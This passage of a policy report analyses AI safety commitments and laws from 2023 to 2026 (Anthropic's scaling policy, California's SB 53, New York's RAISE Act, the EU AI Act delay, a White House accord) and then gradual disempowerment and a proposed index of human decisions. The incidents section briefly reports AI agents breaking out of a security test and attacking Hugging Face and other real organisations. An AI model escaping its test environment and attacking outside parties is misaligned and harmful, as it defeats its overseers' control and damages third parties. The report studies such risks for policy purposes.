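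Version 3.0 did not loosen everything. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. In April the company gave the trust that helps to oversee it the power to request outside reviews, and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Overall, Anthropic has moved from committing to limits towards committing to publish information.

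### From company policies to state laws

Anthropic says one success of its policy is that the principles behind it and similar policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, agree that such frameworks served as a foundation for these laws, and they count 11 other companies that had adopted one.

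Yet Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which "hasn't materialized as of yet". Both statements can be true, because the laws that followed the companies' policies require developers to publish a safety framework but not to pause. The limits in those policies are still voluntary or have been dropped.

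Pahle and colleagues' standard for policy sequences requires anyone who credits the companies' policies for later laws to name a barrier that the policies lowered. One plausible barrier is that lawmakers did not know what to require and companies could call any requirement impractical. By 2025 a dozen companies had written the kind of document that California wanted, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly on the grounds that it would formalise what leading developers already did. Together, these facts are better evidence that the policies lowered this barrier than the order of events alone.

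But diplomacy, as well as Anthropic's example, helped such frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise them. California lawmakers introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that already relied on developers' written safety plans, only five months after the first version of Anthropic's framework. They might have arrived at a similar design without it.

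SB 53 also keeps one of the policies' weaknesses. A large developer must publish and follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, which further separates its promises from what the state can enforce.

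### The veto and what followed

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a "false sense of security". His objection is a version of the absorption claim, applied to the strictest bill proposed.

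When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of experts to advise on rules for the most capable models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put similar provisions into SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The legislature's findings in SB 53 refer to the expert group, which is the most direct evidence in the record that one decision shaped a later law.

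SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is one million dollars per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, so one fine would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. The next table compares SB 53 with the other measures.

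| Measure | What it contains that SB 53 lacks |
| --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care to prevent mass harm, the ability to shut a model down, yearly independent audits from 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | A ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of mass harm, fines of up to 10 million dollars, then 30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, a state office to oversee developers |
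| SB 315, Illinois | Independent audits from 2028 |
| SB 813, California, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies, approved by the state, that certify AI developers |
| AB 1405, California, as introduced in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors |

California went from a strict proposal to a weaker law, whereas the opening claim is about weak measures that lead to strict ones. The failed bill may still have helped, because it made a disclosure law look moderate and its veto led to the report that law drew on. Critics can reply that the state gave up a duty of care and yearly audits in exchange for documents that companies were mostly publishing already. Lawmakers also removed an audit requirement from the disclosure law, SB 53, before they passed it.

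New York offers the best evidence that a weak law can hold back a stronger one. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and brought most of the text close to California's. Hochul presented the result as building on California's framework and creating a common standard. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

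Supporters of the amendments can argue that companies are more likely to follow one standard than several, and that New York still went beyond California on reporting and oversight. The alternative might also have been a veto, as in California. But California's earlier law gave the governor and the industry a weaker text to prefer. This effect, like other forms of pre-emption, would not have shown up in polls.

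The audit provisions fit the opening claim better. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 requires them from 2028. One practical barrier is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Anthropic argues that wide outside review isn't yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. A register of auditors could lower this barrier, and two years' notice gives auditors time to prepare.

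Even so, the dates alone don't show that California's law helped bring about the audits in Illinois. Showing that would require evidence that Illinois lawmakers or witnesses relied on California's experience, for example by arguing that published frameworks had proved impossible to check.

As introduced, SB 813 would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. If certification were lax, the law would protect companies from the courts as well as from stricter rules, and the companies and certifiers that benefited would have a reason to defend it. California's legislature had until 31 August 2026 to pass SB 813 and AB 1405, and the governor had September to sign or veto whatever it passed, so neither bill has yet affected how companies behave.

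### Pre-emption and delay

States could tighten their rules only while the federal government let them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to use federal funding to pressure states. An executive order can make states hesitate even though it can't repeal their laws. Transformer relays a report that the White House asked the speaker of Florida's House to block state regulation.

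Supporters of federal pre-emption say that fifty different laws would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the United States in its competition with China. Critics object that Congress has offered no equivalent national rules in exchange. A weak federal measure that forbade state laws without replacing them would stop states from copying and improving on one another's laws.

State laws might also have the opposite effect and encourage national rules, because companies that face several sets of rules may prefer a single one. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Whether such rules would help depends on whether states could still adopt stricter ones, as countries could under the Montreal Protocol. A federal law that set both minimum and maximum requirements would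 fix them at whatever level Congress could agree on.

A strict law can also be weakened after it passes, as the European Union's AI Act was. The 2024 act imposed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

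Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were finished, while opponents saw it as a concession to industry. Both may be right, but the EU postponed its main deadline by 16 months, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought theirs forward. The delay matters more for structural AI risk than for sudden catastrophes, because high-risk uses are where AI takes over everyday decisions, which is one route to gradual disempowerment. The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the code of practice spells out, had applied since August 2025.

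### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

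On a hopeful reading, the accord repeats the first step of 2023 with stronger content. In its rewritten policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies eventually judge the safety arguments of every leading developer, preferably under national regulation, with voluntary audits until then. If the companies now hire auditors and give them real access, a later Congress would have an established auditing profession and its methods to build on. The administration had also resisted safety rules for most of the previous two years, so a law may have had little chance in 2026 even without the accord.

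On a less hopeful reading, the accord resembles the carmakers' 1998 promise. Most of the leading American developers signed, the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found voluntary programmes most reassuring. OpenAI had asked for compulsory rules three weeks earlier, and several states were considering or preparing for audits. If Congress or the courts treated the accord as the national policy on AI, companies could argue that state audits were unnecessary.

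The accord's supporters could make the second outcome less likely by naming a date on which failure would lead to a compulsory rule, and by judging failure with a measure that outsiders can check. Anthropic's experience suggests that this measure should not depend on a disputed judgement about what a model can do. It would be easier to establish whether an auditor had full access and whether the company published the auditor's report on time.

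### Whether pressure for stricter rules fell

If the commitments and laws absorbed demand for stricter rules, that demand should have fallen among the people who wanted them. The little polling available does not suggest that the public was satisfied. In February 2026 Transformer published a poll of 6,799 likely voters in competitive races for Congress. Given a choice between a ban on AI development and no regulation, 62 percent in the House districts preferred the ban and 20 percent no regulation. Most voters preferred moderate safeguards to either. An advocacy group paid for the poll. Nobody ran the same poll before 2023, so it can't show whether demand had fallen.

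Campaigners and researchers may have been affected more. Some people who had wanted an immediate slowdown argue that the company policies drew talent and money away from arguing for one and into testing models and writing commitments. One of them estimated that this took about 60 percent of the field's resources, which others in the field think is too high. If something like this happened, it resembles the third loop in "shifting the burden", in which the ability to pursue the deeper solution weakens. But a strict law would also need tests of dangerous abilities, so some of this work may have prepared for one.

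Some supporters became less confident in the policies. In early 2025 a comment under *RSPs are pauses done right* noted that even Anthropic hadn't defined its fourth level after about a year and a half, and doubted that American companies would face lasting regulation in time. Hubinger said in 2026 that the case for the policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, that this was now very unlikely, and that people should give the argument less weight. His change of mind is evidence against the strongest version of the opening claim. It doesn't support the absorption claim, because the politics might have been just as unfavourable if Anthropic had never published a policy.

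### Incidents and missing comparisons

Other events in 2026 make it harder to credit or blame the early measures. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The calls for national rules and the White House accord followed within about two months. These incidents probably prompted part of the movement towards both stricter rules and voluntary ones.

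The incidents also exposed a gap in the triggers. Anthropic had planned in most detail for chemical and biological weapons. It had been assessing cyber operations, but they were never a formal category in its policy, and version 3.0 removed the references to them five months before the attack on Hugging Face. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then it no longer had a pledge to pause, so a visible accident apparently led to the kind of pause the pledge had been meant to bring about, at least for a short time.

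A weak measure is riskiest shortly before a crisis, as in the earlier worked example, and SB 53 took effect about seven months before the summer of 2026. The voluntary federal response would fit that pattern, but it would also be expected if the administration opposed binding rules regardless of public opinion. Nobody measured public support for binding rules often enough to tell the two explanations apart.

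There is also no comparable country where AI companies grew as fast without publishing safety policies. Comparing American states doesn't solve this, because New York amended its law to match California's, so the two laws are closer to one case than two. The best available comparison may be within the legislatures. Researchers could study bills that a single decision passed or killed, such as SB 1047, and follow the companies, campaigners and lawmakers on each side. But the pressures behind Newsom's decision on that bill would also have affected later bills.

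Three years is also short compared with the ten years between Germany's two renewable power laws, or the eight before the carmakers' promise had clearly failed. New York's law has yet to take effect, and the first audits in Illinois are due in 2028. By then there will be two years of incident reports under SB 53. If they contain serious incidents that the published frameworks failed to prevent, lawmakers will have a public record of how well companies keep their own rules, which neither they nor Anthropic had in 2023.

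## Ordering measures against structural AI risk

Most AI commitments and laws from 2023 to 2026 deal with what a particular model might do, such as help someone build a weapon. AI could also cause great harm by changing incentives, institutions and the balance of power, even if every system works as intended and nobody misuses it. This is structural AI risk, an idea from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

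They illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as their designers intended, but on one prominent account their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

Some apparent accidents also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim in time to stop, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure, as other engineers in their position would have, to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

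Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk is roughly whether the danger would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. If so, the remedy has to change the situation for everyone. The test doesn't draw a sharp line, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the term's boundaries are vague if it covers every risk in which structural causes are especially important.

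### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the most far-reaching structural risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to workers, and consumers buy about 70 percent of that output. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't ignore them for long.

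If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that need goes away. Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so the change can happen without any human or machine plotting it. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, for example when companies enriched by AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

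Kulveit and colleagues warn that the order of remedies matters. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. A household that used to pay 10,000 dollars a year in tax and receive 6,000 in benefits now pays 1,000 and receives 20,000. It is richer, but if it and others like it refused to pay tax, the government would lose only a tenth as much as before, while the government could ruin them by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because keeping the economy serving people now depends on the state continuing to serve them too. The tax and the payment are parameters, but they could weaken a deeper part of the system, people's existing power over the state, much as herbicide seems to have weakened shared labour in Jimma.

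Kulveit and colleagues list four kinds of mitigation. The first is to measure how much influence people still have. The second is for governments to limit AI's influence, through taxes, required human oversight and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. The third is for governments to strengthen people's own influence, for instance with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that represent individuals. The fourth is research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people, which Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet understands.

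They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind those that don't. But they add that limits may be important intermediate steps towards better solutions. This repeats the opening claim without explaining how one step would lead to the next.

### Objections that affect the order

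*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will own the capital and receive its income. The few who run leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to stay in control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The notes therefore consider a small elite with extreme power the more likely danger. They also question whether handing decisions to AI is bad if the AI is reliable and more competent than the people it replaces.

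One answer to the point about capital is that ownership protects people only while a state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage. If human work loses its value, everyone will be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing if he loses his pension.

Truthful advisers might not be enough for the elite either. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argues that even AI representatives fully loyal to their owners may fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race. More sophisticated diplomats might find a settlement, or cleverer ways to commit to refusing one. He isn't certain, and says the question is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

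The disagreement matters for the choice of a first step mainly because it affects what governments should measure. Someone worried about an elite needs to know which people have influence, which a figure for human influence as a whole would not show.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback loops that make things worse. They show a society moving towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas past technologies provoked movements, countermovements and sudden changes of course. If he is right, public resistance is one of the main protections against gradual disempowerment, and a weak measure that calms people could do more harm than Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests. This danger is smaller if he is wrong and there would be little resistance to weaken.

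### The measures by depth

In *Five Ps*, Nabavi and Browne (2022) applied Meadows's list to AI, grouping her twelve places to intervene into parameter, process, pathway and purpose, with "problem" as the fifth P. They concluded that most initiatives for responsible AI were shallow. For example, a social media company might adjust the software that filters posts while its business still rewards whatever keeps people on the site. Nabavi and Browne reported that some people saw such efforts as good first steps and others as "ethics washing", but had no way to tell which view was right.

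The next table sorts proposed measures against structural risk by the four depths, using a benefits office as the example. The sorting is this report's own, and other readers might place some measures differently.

| Depth | Measures | What they could mean for a benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Taxes on AI revenue or use, caps on automation, subsidies for human work | Software may decide at most 40 percent of claims |
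| Feedbacks | Monitoring and incident reports that an authority must act on | If appeals reverse too many decisions, officials take over those claims again |
| Design | Audit rights, limits on delegating decisions, public reporting | Outside auditors may inspect the software, and only an official may refuse a claim |
| Intent | The goals to which voters, courts and owners hold states and firms | The office aims for correct decisions that claimants can contest, and not only for a low cost per claim |

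Monitoring can belong in two places in the ordering, depending on who receives the reports. Reports to a regulator that has to respond strengthen a self-correcting loop, while reports to the public change who gets which information, which is a matter of design. A public report that obliges nobody to act is therefore a weak measure at a fairly deep place. It is still a useful test of whether small interventions lead to deeper change or prevent it, because both claims concern weak and strict measures as much as shallow and deep ones.

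### An index of human decisions

A government could publish a yearly index of how far people still take part in deciding who gets benefits. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes a similar index for culture. It would be a weighted average of several measures, such as the share of widely watched content made by people. Nobody has tried it.

The benefits index could give equal weight to three measures. The first is the share of claims that an official approves or refuses. The second is the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch when testers secretly plant them in the software's output. The third is the share of appeals that a person hears. The figures below are invented.

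| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims an official decides | 70% | 100% |
| Planted errors officials catch | 80% | 40% |
| Appeals a person hears | 60% | 70% |
| Index (average) | 70% | 70% |

The index hasn't changed, but officials now approve everything and notice half as many mistakes. An index based only on the officials' decisions would have risen from 70 to 100.

Sahoo partly deals with this problem by making a large fall in any one measure trigger a review, in which the organisations using the AI have to justify themselves. In the example, the 40-point fall in errors caught would trigger a review even though the overall index did not change.

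The index could lead to rules in several ways. Claimants' groups would have a figure to campaign with, and officials who feared for their jobs would have a reason to join them. The government would have to keep records of who decided what, and testers would learn how to plant errors that look real. Since a way to measure performance would already exist, lawmakers could then set a legal minimum, such as requiring officials to catch 70 percent of planted errors. With a few years of experience, they might also give every claimant the right to a decision by a person who has time to understand the case. The office's goal might change last, if people came to judge it by whether it explained its refusals and not only by how quickly it paid.

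The same index could also take the place of rules. A minister facing complaints about automated refusals could truthfully reply that officials decide every claim. Journalists would report the headline figure, and managers would learn to protect it, perhaps by letting software choose which claims reach an official. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that rules for AI often have this effect, with compliance rising while the harm moves somewhere less visible. He bases this on complex systems theory and has no data on AI rules, but low-tar cigarettes followed the same pattern.

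Meanwhile the officials who could still judge a difficult claim would leave for more interesting work, like the staff in the insurance company's local branch. If the public later demanded a right to a human decision, few people could make one. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of skill to begin even earlier, because employers and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

The index could therefore lead to deeper change or prevent it. An index based on whether people catch planted errors would be harder to satisfy with signatures alone than one based on who makes the decisions. A law requiring a specific response when the index fell would be harder to ignore than a yearly press release.

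A single number also hides who has the influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 for people's ability to direct events, and acknowledges that the scale does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. If five senior managers wrote the software's rules and everyone else followed them, the office could still score well. The index would need a separate measure for this, such as how many rules the legislature or the public had seen before they took effect.

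### What a good first step needs

The experiments and policy histories suggest five features that would make a weak measure like the index more likely to lead to stricter ones. Nobody has tested all five together, or any of them on AI policy.

The law should require the index to appear with a statement of what it can't do. In Hagmann and colleagues' experiment, a statement like this restored support for the carbon tax and barely reduced support for the nudge. One sentence might be enough, saying that a high score doesn't mean decisions are correct or that claimants can challenge them. Ministers have little reason to volunteer this, so it's safer to put the sentence in the law. This is the only one of the five features based on an experiment, and that experiment lasted a few minutes.

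It also needs a review on a fixed date, with a figure that triggers action. The Montreal Protocol had reviews that could bind its parties, whereas the European carmakers' promise had neither a binding review nor a demanding milestone. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, find that the main AI frameworks include ways to change the rules but don't specify what information would lead to a change. They don't think the omission is necessarily a defect, since very detailed rules can't anticipate everything.

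A trigger can leave the details open and still force a decision. For example, if officials' score on planted errors falls by ten points in a year, the trigger could require the office to stop automating further claims until the legislature votes to let it continue. Those who want more automation would then need to win a majority. The Montreal parties protected their 50 percent cut in a similar way. Given Anthropic's trouble judging its own thresholds, it also seems wise to tie the trigger to something outsiders can count.

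The data should come from someone who doesn't benefit from a good score. The misleading tar figures show the danger, and the EU's own monitoring of car emissions shows how useful agreed figures can be to lawmakers. For the index, an auditor or a court could plant the errors, choose the claims to inspect and follow them from application to decision, including claims that never reached an official.

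AI companies already publish figures of this kind about themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It disclosed that its own models made the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that the potential for disempowerment had become more common over time in feedback from users, though the causes remain uncertain. Such studies show that measurement at scale is possible, but they cover a company's research or private conversations, so nobody can infer from them how much a benefits office has handed over to AI.

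The law that creates the index should leave other authorities free to go further, as the Montreal Protocol did for its member countries. But New York's retreat to something close to California's AI law, which placed no limits on New York, suggests that the absence of formal pre-emption may not be enough. The law creating a national index could at least state that the index sets no standard for what cities and states may require.

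Finally, some group has to gain from the index and gain more if the rules get stricter. Germany's renewable power law had such a group behind it, and Australia's carbon price hardly did. For benefit decisions, the best candidates are probably claimants' groups, lawyers who handle appeals, and officials, who would all welcome a right to a human decision. The firms that compile the index are less reliable allies because, although they would defend the index, they might lose their contracts if a simple legal right made it unnecessary.

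### The dispute over time

Campaigners who want a halt to AI development, or a treaty to limit it, can accept all of this and still say that it takes too long. Germany's two renewable power laws were ten years apart. AI is moving much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of task that leading models complete half the time had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. At that slower rate, the two years' notice that Illinois gave for its audits would be enough for the limit to grow from one hour to about 50. (METR says that its present tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the trend continues.)

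Structural risk depends more directly on how much people hand over to AI than on what AI can do, and this handover has been slower in the wider economy. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, it would take more than four years to reach half. Anthropic's figures show that the handover can go much faster in an organisation that wants it and has suitable models. A benefits office could keep its officials for a decade or replace most of them under one contract.

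Governments might also lose the will to act. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments must pass it before AI revenue removes their reason to care about citizens. It cites oil states as an example, but exaggerates in saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil states are better evidence that a government can provide for its citizens and still give them little say in government.

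Advocates of small steps answer that a halt or a treaty needs abilities that governments don't have yet. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that countries need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, technical means of checking and the political means to punish violations. Within one country, they add, the biggest obstacle to changing such structures tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Incident reports, audits and indexes build some of these abilities. Without them, a treaty might forbid things that nobody could detect.

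This is a good argument for building the capacity, but a weaker one for building it first. The Montreal parties created their expert panels and set their first limits in the same treaty, and the EU could have monitored car emissions while it worked on a law.

A third view is that most of this can wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow danger gives people time to understand it, and that powerful AI could help them respond better later. But Kolt and colleagues think the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, even as the evidence improves. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The analogy fits only if the harm spreads by itself and is hard to undo, which is probably true of the loss of experienced officials' skills. A critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who thought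 complete disempowerment unlikely, agreed that some properties that now protect people would be hard to recover once lost.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, simulated people losing their capacity to govern. Without countermeasures, the loss became irreversible in 15 to 20 years. With standard countermeasures, such as ways to contest AI decisions, it took 25 to 35 years. Sahoo concludes that these measures fail because using them requires the capacity that people are losing. But Germany took ten years to move from its weak law to its strong one, so a delay of that length could be valuable if governments used it. The time spans depend on the model's assumptions and don't predict how long the loss would take in a real country.

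This suggests ordering measures first by how soon the chance to take them will disappear, and only then by depth. An office can introduce a tax or a cap on automation in almost any year, but it can't easily rehire people with twenty years' experience of difficult claims. It should therefore act early to keep enough of them working on such claims, even though this costs money and looks inefficient.

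Governments can also overlap the steps. Suppose the index needs two years to produce useful figures, a legal minimum takes another three, and a right to a human decision takes four more, including two for drafting. In sequence, the steps take nine years. If lawmakers draft the right while the first figures come in and don't wait for the minimum, they could have it in four. If an office will lose its experienced officials within six years, the nine-year plan would establish the right three years too late for them to use it.

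Overlapping the measures helps when the barrier is a lack of knowledge or staff, but less when it is a lack of support. Claimants' groups may need several years to become strong enough to win the vote, and losing it could set them back. If the office will lose its officials within three years, neither plan is fast enough. In that case, only a freeze on automation would keep the right possible, and lawmakers would have to pass it before the index had produced any figures to justify it.
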